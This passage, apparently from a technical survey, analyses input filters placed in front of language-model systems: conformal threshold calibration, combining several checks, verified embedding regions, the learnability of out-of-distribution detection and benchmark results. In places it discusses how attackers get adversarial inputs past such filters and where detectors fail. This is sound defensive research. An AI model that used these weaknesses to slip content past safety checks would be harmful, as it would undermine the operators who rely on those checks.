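Ganguly and colleagues conclude that a filter should learn what safe text looks like and flag everything else, since nobody can list every future attack. They claim in support that adversarial prompts are out-of-distribution by definition. This is plausible for a Base64 string but does not help with the match report that contains a racial slur. A filter that uses a distance score may well accept that report because nearly all of it resembles safe text, while a classifier trained on examples of racist abuse has a good chance of catching it.

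## What can be proved about thresholds, combined checks and detection

A filter rejects inputs by comparing their scores with a threshold that the operator chooses. A short counting argument gives a threshold with a guaranteed limit on false alarms for almost any score, whether it comes from a word list or a neural network. Detection is much harder to guarantee because doing so requires assumptions about bad inputs that nobody has seen yet.

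### Calibrating a threshold on good inputs

Suppose the publisher sets aside 100 good articles that played no part in building the score, sorts their suspicion scores from lowest to highest, and then receives a new good article. Assume the 101 articles are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. If no scores are tied, the new article is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability of being among the five highest is 5/101, or 4.95%. It is among the five highest exactly when it scores above the 96th smallest calibration score. A filter with that score as its threshold raises an alarm on a new good article with a probability of at most 5/101, since ties can only lower the figure. The 95th smallest score would be slightly too low to keep the probability under 5%, since without ties it gives 6/101, or 5.9%.

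For *n* calibration texts and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the *k*-th smallest score, with

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example, 101 × 0.95 is 95.95, so *k* is 96. This method is known as split conformal prediction, after the split between training data and calibration data.

The same rule has a second form, the conformal p-value. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, prints it for scores that are low when an input is odd. For a suspicion score it becomes

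*p*(*x*) = (1 + number of calibration texts with *u*(*x*ᵢ) ≥ *u*(*x*)) / (*n* + 1),

and the filter flags the text if *p*(*x*) ≤ α. The 1 in the numerator counts the new text itself, so *p* can never fall below 1/(*n* + 1). A 5% target therefore needs at least 19 calibration texts, and a 0.1% target at least 999. In the earlier base-rate example, 0.1% was roughly the false-alarm rate at which nine in ten alarms were right.

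The 5/101 figure is an average over possible calibration sets, but an operator usually draws only one. For continuous scores, the false-alarm rate from a given set of 100 texts follows a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 96. Its mean is 4.95% and its standard deviation is √(5 × 96 / (101² × 102)), or 2.1 percentage points. About 90% of calibration sets give a rate between 2% and 9%, and 44% give a rate above 5%. With 1,000 calibration texts, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

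An operator who wants more certainty about the particular calibration set in use can choose a stricter threshold. With the 99th smallest of 100 scores as the threshold, the realised false-positive rate stays below 5% for 96% of calibration sets, but the average rate drops to 2% and the filter catches fewer bad inputs. This calculation assumes that the operator chooses the rank before seeing the scores. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives a bound on the false-positive rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so an operator can look at the scores before choosing a threshold.

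Bates and colleagues also prove that the p-values for a batch of texts can be used to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false, even though the p-values depend on one another through a shared calibration set. The usual procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of *m* texts and flags the *r* smallest, where *r* is the largest number for which the *r*-th p-value is at most *rq*/*m* and *q* is the permitted false discovery rate. This controls something close to precision without requiring the base rate, but it needs a lot of calibration data. Suppose a batch of 1,000 texts contains 10 bad ones and *q* is 10%. With 100 calibration texts, no p-value is below 1/101, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 texts score above every calibration text. With 1,000 calibration texts, ten such texts are enough. They call this control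 relatively weak because it too is an average over calibration sets.

Exchangeability fails if traffic changes after calibration, for instance when an election fills the news with unfamiliar names. It also fails if the operator calibrates on texts that were used to fit the score. Training texts tend to lie closer to their class means than new texts do, so a threshold set from their Mahalanobis distances is too low. *ConfHit* mentions extensions for known kinds of shift that weight some calibration texts more than others, but these require an estimate of how the traffic has changed.

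Bad texts in the calibration set can raise the threshold, which lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. If three of the 100 texts are unnoticed spam with the three highest scores, the threshold (the 96th smallest score) is the second highest score among the 97 good texts. The average false-alarm rate then falls to 2/98, or about 2%.

Even with perfect calibration, the guarantee covers good inputs as a whole, not each kind separately. If 90% of good articles are agency reports with a false-alarm rate of 1% and 10% are satirical columns with a rate of 41%, the overall rate is 5%. Separate thresholds for the two groups would fix this, provided the filter can tell them apart and has enough calibration texts of each kind.

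Calibration uses no bad texts, so a score that assigned each text a random number would still meet the 5% target but catch only about 5% of bad texts. A score that ranked bad texts as less suspicious than good ones would catch even fewer. The guarantee also still holds when an attacker finds a wording that scores below the threshold.

### The arithmetic of combining checks

Using several checks gives a filter more chances to catch a bad input, but also more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose three checks each have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the filter rejects a text if any of them flags it. If their false alarms are independent, a good text passes all three with probability 0.95³, so the filter's false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. The rate is 5% if the checks always flag the same good texts, and 15% if no two checks ever flag the same good text.

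If three checks raise false alarms independently, each can have a false-alarm rate of only 1 − 0.95^(1/3), or about 1.7%, to keep the total at 5%. Dividing 5% by three gives a slightly stricter rate of 1.67%, which keeps the total at or below 5% however the false alarms overlap. Either way, each check needs a higher threshold and will catch fewer bad inputs.

Suppose each check catches 60% of bad inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 45% at 1.7%, about a third of that rate. If their detections are independent, three checks at 1.7% together catch 1 − 0.55³, or 83%, of bad inputs. If they all catch the same bad inputs, they catch only 45%, which is worse than the 60% from a single check at 5%. Combining the checks is therefore better only if they miss different inputs often enough. For example, if all three give the same result on a share *s* of bad inputs and independent results on the rest,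 the combination is better only when *s* is below about 61%.

The opposite rule is to reject a text only if all three checks fire. At the original thresholds, if the checks are independent on both good and bad texts, the false alarm rate falls to 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and the detection rate falls to 0.6³, or 22%. If 1% of the traffic is bad, precision rises from 11% for a single check to 95%, but the filter misses more than three quarters of the bad texts.

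Because agreement is so rare on good texts, this rule also allows much lower thresholds. Each check can have a false-alarm rate of 0.05^(1/3), or 36.8%, before the total reaches 5%. Suppose each catches 90% of bad inputs at that threshold. The two rules then compare as follows, with independent false alarms and a total false-alarm rate of 5% in every row:

| Rule | False-alarm rate of each check | Detection rate of each check | Combined detection if independent | Combined detection if the checks catch the same inputs |
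|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 5% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reject if any of three fires | 1.7% | 45% | 83% | 45% |
| Reject only if all three fire | 36.8% | 90% | 73% | 90% |

Flagging an input when any check flags it suits checks that catch different kinds of bad input, such as a perplexity check for garbled text and a safety classifier for fluent threats. Requiring all checks to agree is better suited to checks that catch the same bad inputs but make unrelated mistakes on good ones. Two similar scores from similar embeddings may suit neither rule, because they can share both their detections and their false alarms. Only experiments can show which of these cases real checks resemble.

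The operator can account for overlap between the checks' false alarms without guessing how large it is. One way is to compute a conformal p-value for each check, take the smallest as the filter's score, and calibrate a threshold for that score on a second set of good texts. The counting argument applies to this combined score as long as its formula is fixed before the second calibration. If the checks flag the same good texts, calibration will give each check a threshold above 1.7%. The same method works equally well for a learned combination of the checks. How far their detections will overlap on future bad inputs remains unknown.

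### Certified regions around sentence embeddings

Calibration controls an average error rate, whereas formal verification proves that a classifier gives the same label to every point in some region of its input space. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, apply verification to two classifiers that recognise questions a chatbot must handle with care. One detects questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other detects medical queries. A sentence encoder turns each sentence into an embedding, and a small neural network with 30 inputs assigns the label.

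Each region is a box, which contains every point *z* whose coordinates satisfy *a*ⱼ ≤ *z*ⱼ ≤ *b*ⱼ for all *j*. For example, suppose the network's score for "medical" exceeds its score for "other" by 2*z*₁ − *z*₂, and in the box, *z*₁ lies between 1 and 2 and *z*₂ between 0 and 1. The difference is smallest at *z*₁ = 1 and *z*₂ = 1, where it is 1, so the label is "medical" at all of the box's infinitely many points.

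A real network also has non-linear steps. The verifier ERAN bounds the possible outputs of each step a little too loosely, so it sometimes fails to prove a true claim. Marabou, another verifier, analyses the linear pieces of the network exactly and verified more boxes, but such precision usually takes more computation.

The simplest boxes are cubes centred on the embeddings of known sentences. Casadio and colleagues measured how many cubes ERAN could verify and how many variants of the known sentences fell inside at least one cube. They made the variants by adding typing errors, changing words and, for the medical data, paraphrasing automatically.

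| Cubes | Chatbot questions: verified | Chatbot questions: variants inside | Medical queries: verified | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending 0.005 in each direction | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Extending 0.05 in each direction | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |

Most of the small cubes passed verification, but for the medical data they contained only 10 of the 11,209 variants. Cubes ten times as wide have 10³⁰ times the volume, but verification then nearly always fails.

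A box can contain so few sentences because sentences are discrete. Changing one word makes the embedding jump, and most points in between correspond to no sentence. The number of dimensions reduces the count further, because a sentence has to fall within the limits on all 30 coordinates. If it had an independent 90% chance of doing so on each, it would land in the box only 4% of the time.

Boxes that follow the meaning of a sentence do better. Casadio et al. embedded each sentence together with its variants, drew a box around the group, and trained the network on the hardest points in such boxes. With their best settings, Marabou verified 22% of the boxes for chatbot questions and 73% for medical queries. The verified boxes contained 22% and 71% of the test variants, respectively. These containment figures are inflated because the test variants came from the same original sentences and methods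 as the variants that define the boxes. They don't measure how often a new user's question will land in a box, and Casadio et al. acknowledge that some unseen medical queries fall outside.

The proof also doesn't cover the encoder that produces the embeddings. If the encoder places an unrelated sentence inside a box, the network is guaranteed to give it the box's label, even if that label is wrong. Unrelated sentences appeared in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes for chatbot questions. One was "You a chump", a variant of an insult that has nothing to do with machines.

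Casadio and colleagues propose a runtime filter as future work. The best verifier can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, but even the base version of BERT, an early language model, has about 110 million. They suggest verifying a small classifier instead and placing it in front of a large language model, where it would redirect critical questions to a system with fixed rules. The boxes would guarantee the handling of some questions, while the classifier would judge the rest without a guarantee. A filter that rejected everything outside the boxes would turn away most ordinary rephrasings if the boxes were as sparse as those for chatbot questions.

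### When out-of-distribution detection is learnable

A more general question is whether any method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from good examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, consider a family of situations *D*, each with its own good inputs, bad inputs and base rate π. Detection is learnable for this family if a single training method satisfies

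E[*R*_D(filter learned from *n* good inputs) − lowest possible *R*_D] ≤ ε(*n*)

for every *D*, where ε(*n*) shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. Here *R*_D is the expected error in situation *D*, and "lowest possible" refers to the best filter the method could have chosen. The definition therefore does not require perfect detection, only that the filter approaches the best available one.

Even this is impossible if the family includes every conceivable situation, except in the trivial case where the method has no real choice between filters. The main obstacle is overlap between good and bad inputs. Suppose a fraction π of traffic is bad, 10% of good texts are articles about telecom networks, and every bad text looks exactly like one of those articles. A filter that rejects all such articles is wrong on 0.1 × (1 − π) of the traffic, while one that accepts them is wrong on π of it. Rejecting them is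 better only if π is above 1/11 (about 9%). The good training texts contain no information about π, so collecting more of them doesn't show which filter is better.

Fang and colleagues turn this observation into a necessary condition for learnability. The lowest error on mixed traffic must equal the weighted sum of the separate lowest errors on good and bad inputs. In the example, that sum is 0, because a filter that accepts everything makes no errors on good texts and one that rejects everything makes none on bad texts. But any one filter makes some errors on the mixture. They prove that, for neural networks and for filters based on confidence or energy scores, any such overlap rules out learnability when there is one in-distribution class. They conjecture that there are exceptions with several classes.

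Measuring success by AUROC does not remove the difficulty, although AUROC does not depend on the base rate. Suppose good traffic consists of two texts, A and B, in equal numbers. If every bad input is a copy of A, ranking A as more suspicious than B gives an AUROC of 0.75, and the opposite ranking gives 0.25. If every bad input is a copy of B, the two values swap. The training data are identical in both situations, so no method can choose the right ranking in both.

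Detection can be impossible even when good and bad inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues prove this assuming that the method could flag any given input, that at least one of its filters accepts infinitely many inputs, and that its filters have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the filters can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way, and it is finite for ordinary neural networks of a fixed size. A finite VC dimension normally ensures that learning works in standard classification, but it does not here because bad inputs may lie in any gap between the good examples.

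For sufficiently large neural networks, detection on separated inputs is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Text with a length limit meets this condition, but this helps little in practice because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and a limit of 512 tokens allow about 10²²⁹² full-length texts. For one in-distribution class, Fang et al. also prove that the method must be able to represent almost every division of the inputs into good and bad.

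It is more useful to assume a gap between good and bad inputs. Fang and colleagues show that if every bad input is more than a distance τ from every good one, detection is learnable under suitable conditions, and the nearest-neighbour score is one method that works. This supports distance checks for far-OOD inputs such as the Portuguese recipe, provided the embedding separates them from the news. They leave near-OOD detection open and conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

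In a reply, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that this picture is too pessimistic because the definition demands one sample size that suffices for every situation. The paper also considers non-uniform learnability, which lets the number of good examples needed depend on the situation. Under this weaker definition, detection is learnable whenever there is a gap τ, and a single sample size suffices if the region of good inputs also has a limited diameter. Without a gap, detection is still non-uniformly learnable if the good and bad inputs do not overlap and the probability density of either kind varies smoothly enough. If the only condition is that they do not overlap, detection can be impossible even under the weaker definition, which disproves a conjecture by Fang et al.

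With a gap, the method of Garov and Chaudhuri amounts to accepting a text only if it lies within τ of a training text. It never accepts a bad text, because all bad texts are further away than that, but it rejects good texts until the training data cover the region they come from. For example, if good texts evenly fill a 30-dimensional ball of radius 2τ, each training text covers at most 1/2³⁰ of the volume, so accepting most good texts requires around a billion examples. Real embeddings are probably concentrated in fewer directions, which would reduce the number needed. Garov and Chaudhuri similarly suggest that existing methods may do well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties.

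All these results concern methods that train without bad examples, so they do not apply directly to safety classifiers.

### Why detecting adversarial inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

An attacker can close the gap between good and bad inputs by changing as little as possible. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a limit on how much easier it can be to detect such a change than to recover the right label despite it. Given a detector robust to changes up to a distance ε, one can construct a classifier robust to changes up to ε/2.

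The construction takes an altered text *x*, searches all texts within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns the protected classifier's label for that text. The search always succeeds if the detector accepts the original text, because the original is within ε/2 of *x*. Any text the search finds is within ε/2 of *x* and so within ε of the original. By assumption, the detector accepts a text this close only if the classifier labels it correctly, so the returned label is correct.

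Distance can be the number of words an attacker has replaced with synonyms, as long as each replacement is reversible. A detector that is robust to four replacements can then be turned into a classifier that is robust to two. For an article of 100 words with ten synonyms each, this classifier must search up to 496,001 texts and run the detector on each one. A search that allowed four replacements would cover about 39 billion texts. The classifier is therefore impractical, but it needs no more training data than the detector.

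Tramèr uses the result to check published claims about 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. It is much more likely that the tests overstated how well these detectors worked than that the researchers had come close to solving robust classification without noticing.

The proof ignores computing time, so it does not rule out an efficient robust detector where no efficient robust classifier exists. It also assumes that the detector withstands every change within ε, including changes by an attacker who knows the filter. Stopping only careless attackers, or a fixed set of known tricks, is an easier task, and success at it implies nothing about robust classification.

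## Benchmark results for single checks

The proofs do not establish how often a given check catches unfamiliar text in practice, so researchers estimate this with benchmarks built from existing datasets. They train a classifier on one dataset, whose held-out texts count as familiar, and treat texts from other datasets as unfamiliar. The check computes a suspicion score for every text, and AUROC and FPR@95 summarise how well the scores separate the two groups. Nobody has to label texts individually, because the source dataset determines each text's group.

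### How the choice of datasets sets the difficulty

Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to sort HuffPost headlines into the site's seven most common categories, then tested it on other kinds of text. The table gives their results for the nearest-neighbour check. The last column is FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar texts that the check accepted when it accepted 95% of familiar headlines.

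| Unfamiliar texts | Average words | AUROC | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost headlines from ten other categories | 10 | 0.801 | 73.9% |
| Tweets on similar topics | 30 | 0.929 | 34.4% |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 10 | 0.964 | 22.1% |
| Customer reviews (Yelp) | 133 | 0.995 | 2.2% |
| Texts in nine languages other than English | 19 | 0.996 | 1.4% |
| Whole film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 0.998 | 0.2% |

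The classifier and the check are the same in every row. A paper that tested the check only on whole film reviews could report nearly perfect detection, even though the check misses three quarters of the unfamiliar texts when they are other headlines.

Some of the difference probably comes from length. SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews, but the SST-2 sentences and the familiar headlines both average 10 words, while the full IMDB reviews average 231. The low-confidence check accepted 61.3% of the SST-2 sentences and only 19.6% of the IMDB reviews. A check that only counted words would separate headlines from full reviews almost perfectly but would be nearly useless on the SST-2 sentences. A high AUROC on IMDB is therefore weak evidence that a check responds to topic. Source and style cause the same problem, since a first-person review differs from a headline whatever its topic.

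Taking both groups from one dataset and splitting them by category removes most of these cues. The unfamiliar headlines in the first row have the same source, style and length as the familiar ones, and that row has the lowest AUROC. However, this design makes some of the labels doubtful. Baran and colleagues merged the most similar of HuffPost's 42 categories, leaving 17, but the classifier still correctly labelled only 82.4% of the headlines from its seven known categories. If the known categories are this easy to confuse, some headlines from the other ten probably fit a known category too, and accepting them would do no harm.

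A check's results can depend on which of two datasets the classifier was trained on. When Baran and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB and used SST-2 as the unfamiliar set, the nearest-neighbour check reached an AUROC of 0.978 and accepted 12.5% of the SST-2 sentences. When they swapped the datasets, the AUROC was 0.872 and the check accepted 88.3% of the IMDB reviews. Counting words should separate the two datasets well in either direction, so checks based on a fine-tuned model can miss even an obvious difference in length.

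### Eight checks on the same classifier

The 2023 benchmark compared eight checks that an operator can add to a finished classifier without further training or examples of unfamiliar text. Three of them are the low-confidence, energy and nearest-neighbour checks. The other five also come from image research:

- ReAct caps unusually large values inside the network, which otherwise make it overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.
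- KL-Matching compares the output probabilities with the average probabilities for each class.
- GradNorm measures the size of the gradient at the last layer, on the assumption that familiar inputs produce larger gradients.
- DICE computes the output from a selected subset of the weights.
- ViM combines the embedding with the logits.

Besides the headlines, Baran and colleagues tested two kinds of shift separately. For new topics, they trained on newsgroup posts about computers, politics or sports and tested on posts about the other two subjects. For new sources, they trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB, SST-2 or Yelp and tested on the other two datasets, which have the same labels. Each design gives six pairs of datasets. The table shows AUROC, and the values in the columns for new topics and new sources are averages over the six pairs.

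| Check | Other headline categories | New topics | New sources | Nonsense headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.742 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.590 |
| Energy | 0.776 | 0.957 | 0.813 | 0.601 |
| ReAct | 0.775 | 0.956 | 0.817 | 0.600 |
| GradNorm | 0.772 | 0.952 | 0.722 | 0.605 |
| KL-Matching | 0.629 | 0.782 | 0.497 | 0.506 |
| DICE | 0.582 | 0.533 | 0.478 | 0.512 |
| ViM | 0.799 | 0.981 | 0.912 | 0.607 |
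| Nearest neighbour | 0.801 | 0.966 | 0.923 | 0.676 |

The nearest-neighbour check and ViM, which both use the embedding, did best. Energy did better than low confidence on new topics but not on new sources, probably because a restaurant review contains many of the words that mark a film review as positive or negative, so the classifier can still produce large logits. The classifier may also label the restaurant review correctly, in which case accepting it does no harm. Baran and colleagues did not report the classifier's accuracy on the new sources, so the benchmark doesn't show how many of the missed inputs were mislabelled.

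DICE and KL-Matching sometimes did worse than chance. With Yelp as the familiar set and IMDB as the unfamiliar one, DICE had an AUROC of 0.268, so it usually rated the unfamiliar reviews as less suspicious than the familiar ones. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.732 but lower the result for IMDB against SST-2 from 0.846 to 0.154. An operator with no examples of the unfamiliar text can't tell which direction to use. Some of the weakness may come from the settings, which came from the original papers and were not tuned for text.

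Although ViM scored an AUROC of 0.906 at distinguishing headlines from whole film reviews, it accepted 86.5% of the reviews at the threshold that accepted 95% of the headlines. The nearest-neighbour check accepted only 0.2% of the reviews. Baran and colleagues suspect that ViM handles long texts poorly after training on short ones.

The last column covers nonsense headlines, made by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category while keeping each headline's word count. Nonsense made from the seven known categories was the hardest material in the benchmark to detect, and the nearest-neighbour check accepted 85.7% of it. The paper concludes that the classifier behaves much like a model that ignores word order, so it still classifies a string of political words as politics. Nonsense made from the ten unfamiliar categories was easier to detect than the real headlines, with an AUROC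 of 0.887 compared with 0.801. The comparison did not include perplexity, which depends on word order and should be much better at finding such text.

### Learning which tokens to compare

A newer check, AP-OOD, shows how much the ranking can change with another model. Hofmann and colleagues designed it for text generators, which have no class labels and therefore need a simpler form of Mahalanobis distance with a single mean. They write the squared distance as a sum over directions *w*ⱼ,

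*d*² = Σⱼ (*w*ⱼ · *z̄* − *w*ⱼ · μ)²,

where *z̄* is the average of a text's token vectors and μ is the average of *z̄* over the training texts. AP-OOD replaces the plain averages with weighted ones. In direction *w*ⱼ, a token vector *z*ₛ gets a weight proportional to exp(β *w*ⱼ · *z*ₛ), and the same rule applied to all tokens in the training texts gives a separate μⱼ. The constant β controls how strongly the average concentrates on a few tokens, and β = 0 gives all tokens equal weight. Training chooses the directions to keep the distances of familiar texts small, with a penalty that stops the *w*ⱼ from shrinking to zero.

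In the earlier example, familiar texts had token vectors at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), unfamiliar texts had token vectors at (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and every plain average was (0, 0). Take *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1. For a familiar text, the products *w* · *z* are 2 and −2, so the first token gets 98% of the weight and the weighted average of the products is 1.93. For an unfamiliar text, both products and their weighted average are 0. The training texts also average 1.93, so the squared distance is 0 for a familiar text and 3.7 for an unfamiliar one.

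Hofmann and colleagues tested the check on PEGASUS, a model fine-tuned to summarise BBC articles. The table shows the share of unfamiliar texts the check accepted when it used embeddings of the input text and a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts.

| Unfamiliar texts | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 99.4% | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from 38 news publications | 88.5% | 64.0% | 5.8% |
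| Reddit posts | 51.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Casual dialogues | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Average | 60.6% | 39.7% | 4.7% |

The nearest-neighbour check was the best of the eight on the RoBERTa classifier, but it is the worst of these three on embeddings of the article. On embeddings of the generated summary, it did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance, at 39.0% against 41.5%, while AP-OOD averaged 16.3%. A ranking from one model therefore does not reliably predict the ranking on another model, or even on different embeddings from the same model.

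In the first row, the check has to tell one news publisher's articles from another's. This is useful for a summariser because a change of publisher predicts failures. Earlier researchers found that models trained on BBC articles often summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A topic classifier would probably label most of those CNN articles correctly, so a filter that rejected them would mainly add false alarms.

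AP-OOD's advantage over Mahalanobis distance also depends partly on having unfamiliar text to tune it with. Hofmann and colleagues trained it only on familiar texts, but they chose its settings by testing on a separate collection of unfamiliar web text. In another experiment on the same task, the average acceptance rate was 4.0% with the setting β at 0.25, 18.2% at 2, and 58.6% at 0. An operator without suitable unfamiliar text would have to guess β, while plain Mahalanobis distance has no such setting.

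AP-OOD's gain over Mahalanobis distance was much smaller on a model that translates English into French. Across eight unfamiliar datasets, the average AUROC rose from 0.710 to 0.748, and the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted fell from 80.5% to 75.3%. Adding 100,000 sentences of web text to the training as examples of unfamiliar input lowered this share to 49.4%. Even with these examples, AP-OOD's AUROC on legal texts stayed near 0.6.

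The two measures can also rank checks differently. On Pythia-160M, a small general language model, AP-OOD detected posts from the forum 4chan with an AUROC of 0.880, against 0.651 for perplexity. But at the 95% threshold, AP-OOD accepted 88.3% of the posts, while perplexity accepted 72.7%. An operator who needs to accept nearly all familiar text would do better with perplexity here.

AP-OOD needs more computation than Mahalanobis distance. For a batch of 32 texts of 512 tokens each, Hofmann and colleagues measured 6.58 milliseconds for AP-OOD and 0.52 for Mahalanobis distance. Both checks also require an encoder run, which took 28.43 milliseconds. Generating the summaries took about 35 seconds, so either check adds almost no time by comparison. A text classifier has no generation step to skip, and with an encoder of the same speed, AP-OOD would add about 23% to its running time and Mahalanobis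 distance about 2%.

### Changing the classifier instead of the score

Changing the model that produces the probabilities, while keeping the low-confidence score, can also improve detection. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) does this with a BERT classifier that labels SST-2 sentences as positive or negative. Each layer of BERT has twelve attention heads, which pass information between tokens. The researchers made three copies of the model, kept six heads per layer in each, fine-tuned the copies and merged them into one network that runs about as fast as the original.

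The paper tests two ways of choosing which heads to remove. Taylor pruning uses gradients to estimate how much each head matters to the classification. The other method switches off one head at a time and measures the effect on accuracy, on the separation of film reviews from AG News articles, or on both. It permanently removes the head whose loss does the least damage, then repeats the process. The final test excluded AG News, so the results below are averages over all the other unfamiliar datasets, near and far.

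| Classifier | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.702 | 70.6% |
| One pruned copy, Taylor pruning | 0.710 | 68.6% |
| One pruned copy, heads chosen with AG News | 0.750 | 56.2% |
| Three merged copies, Taylor pruning | 0.719 | 62.6% |
| Three merged copies, heads chosen with AG News | 0.776 | 55.1% |

Much of the improvement comes from using unfamiliar text to choose which heads to prune, since a single copy pruned this way had a lower FPR@95 than three merged copies pruned without it. The original BERT and the best merged model were both 92.55% accurate on familiar sentences, so accuracy did not reflect the difference in detection.

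Near-OOD text remained hard to detect. The best merged model had an AUROC of 0.710 and an FPR@95 of 69.4% on the near-OOD datasets, compared with 0.776 and 55.1% on the near and far datasets combined. Depending on which class counts as positive, 69.4% is either the share of near-OOD texts that the filter accepts or the share of familiar texts that it flags, and either rate would be too high for most operators.

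### Scoring routing and rejection together

AUROC measures only how well a filter separates good inputs from bad, but an operator also needs the good ones to get the right label. *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) presents GQR-Bench, which measures both. A router must send each query to a language model for law, finance or health, or reject it. It trains on about 9,600 queries per domain and no bad ones. The bad test queries come from seven datasets: three of toxic, offensive or hateful English, one of offensive Danish, one of Slovak hate speech, one of general factual questions and one of questions about machine learning. The router is both the protected classifier and the filter, and the benchmark does not run the language models behind it.

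The GQR-Score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

GQR-Score = 2 × *A*_ID × *A*_OOD / (*A*_ID + *A*_OOD).

*A*_ID is the share of valid queries that the router sends to the right domain, so both rejected and misrouted valid queries count as errors. *A*_OOD is the share of bad queries that it rejects, averaged over the seven datasets. A router that rejects everything has an *A*_ID of 0 and a score of 0, whereas the ordinary mean of the two accuracies would give it 50%.

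| Router | *A*_ID | *A*_OOD | GQR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7% |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.99 | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7% |
| WideMLP, threshold 0.75 | 93.7% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| fastText | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 26.4% | 99.8% | 41.7% |
| Fine-tuned multilingual BERT, threshold 0.99 | 99.9% | 19.8% | 33.1% |

WideMLP is a small network that has one hidden layer and ignores word order. Šléher and colleagues trained it to give each of the three domains a separate probability instead of using softmax, so all three probabilities can be low at once. The router rejects a query if none reaches the threshold. FastText uses ready-made word embeddings with a simple yes-or-no classifier for each domain, and it rejects a query if all three classifiers output no.

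In the paper's main result, WideMLP achieves 95.7% of the best language model's score. The paper gives WideMLP's running time as under a millisecond in some places, but its own measurement is 3.59 milliseconds for a single query, compared with 62.75 for Llama 3.1. Only fastText takes less than a millisecond, at 0.09, and its score is 87% of Llama's.

WideMLP wrongly rejects or misroutes 15.5% of valid queries, more than three times Llama's 4.3%. Users would notice this difference, but the score hides it because WideMLP makes up for it in *A*_OOD. Llama's weak point there is the machine-learning questions, of which it rejects only 46%, while WideMLP rejects 94%. That dataset has 128 questions but counts as much as the 5,935 texts in the largest hate-speech set. If every bad query counted equally, the rejection rate would be 95.2% for Llama and 92.3% for WideMLP, and WideMLP's GQR-Score would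 be 92.4% of Llama's. The right weights depend on which bad queries a service receives.

The choice of threshold makes the comparison less certain. The benchmark has no bad queries for validation, so only the test results can show that 0.99 works best for WideMLP. That threshold is probably much too lenient for BERT, which still handles 99.9% of valid queries correctly with it. A stricter threshold might give BERT a far better score. The comparison would be fairer if each router's threshold were set so that all have the same false-alarm rate.

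Šléher and colleagues also ran Llama Guard, a safety classifier that cannot route. Its 8-billion-parameter version flagged 93.3% of the largest hate-speech set but only 0.1% of the general factual questions, and averaged 22.6% across the seven datasets. The researchers call this performance surprisingly weak, but the low rate on factual questions is correct because a harmless question does not break a content policy by being off-topic. The low rates on offensive Danish (5.2%) and Slovak hate speech (7.5%) are more concerning.

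GQR-Bench has the same confound as other benchmarks because its valid and bad queries come from different datasets. The unsafe texts are mostly insults and hate speech. The benchmark has no separate set of dangerous questions about medicine or law, which would be much harder to distinguish from valid ones.

### False alarms on an operator's own traffic

FPR@95, as Baran and colleagues and Hofmann and colleagues use it, fixes the false-alarm rate at 5% and measures the share of unfamiliar texts that get through. The 5% applies to familiar texts from the benchmark's dataset and may not hold for the texts an operator wants to accept. In the nearest-neighbour results, a threshold that accepts 95% of HuffPost headlines flags about 66% of the benchmark's tweets. The benchmark counts those as detections, but if the publisher's classifier also has to label tweets, many would be false alarms.

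The valid queries in GQR-Bench have the same limitation. They come from one dataset per domain, and the router trains on other queries from the same three datasets. Its accuracy on the valid queries doesn't show how often it would reject a finance question phrased in the style of another website.

Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that a large share of plausible out-of-distribution inputs remains untested, and more benchmark datasets would cover more kinds of bad input. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure than the detection rate because it requires no bad examples. An operator can run the filter on a random sample of its own acceptable texts. If the true rate is about 5%, a sample of roughly 1,800 texts estimates it to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

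## Experiments that compare combined checks with single ones

No single check did best on every kind of bad input in the benchmarks, which is a good reason to combine several. Researchers have done this by computing one score at every layer of a model, computing several different scores from one model, taking scores from several encoders, or arranging checks in a cascade.

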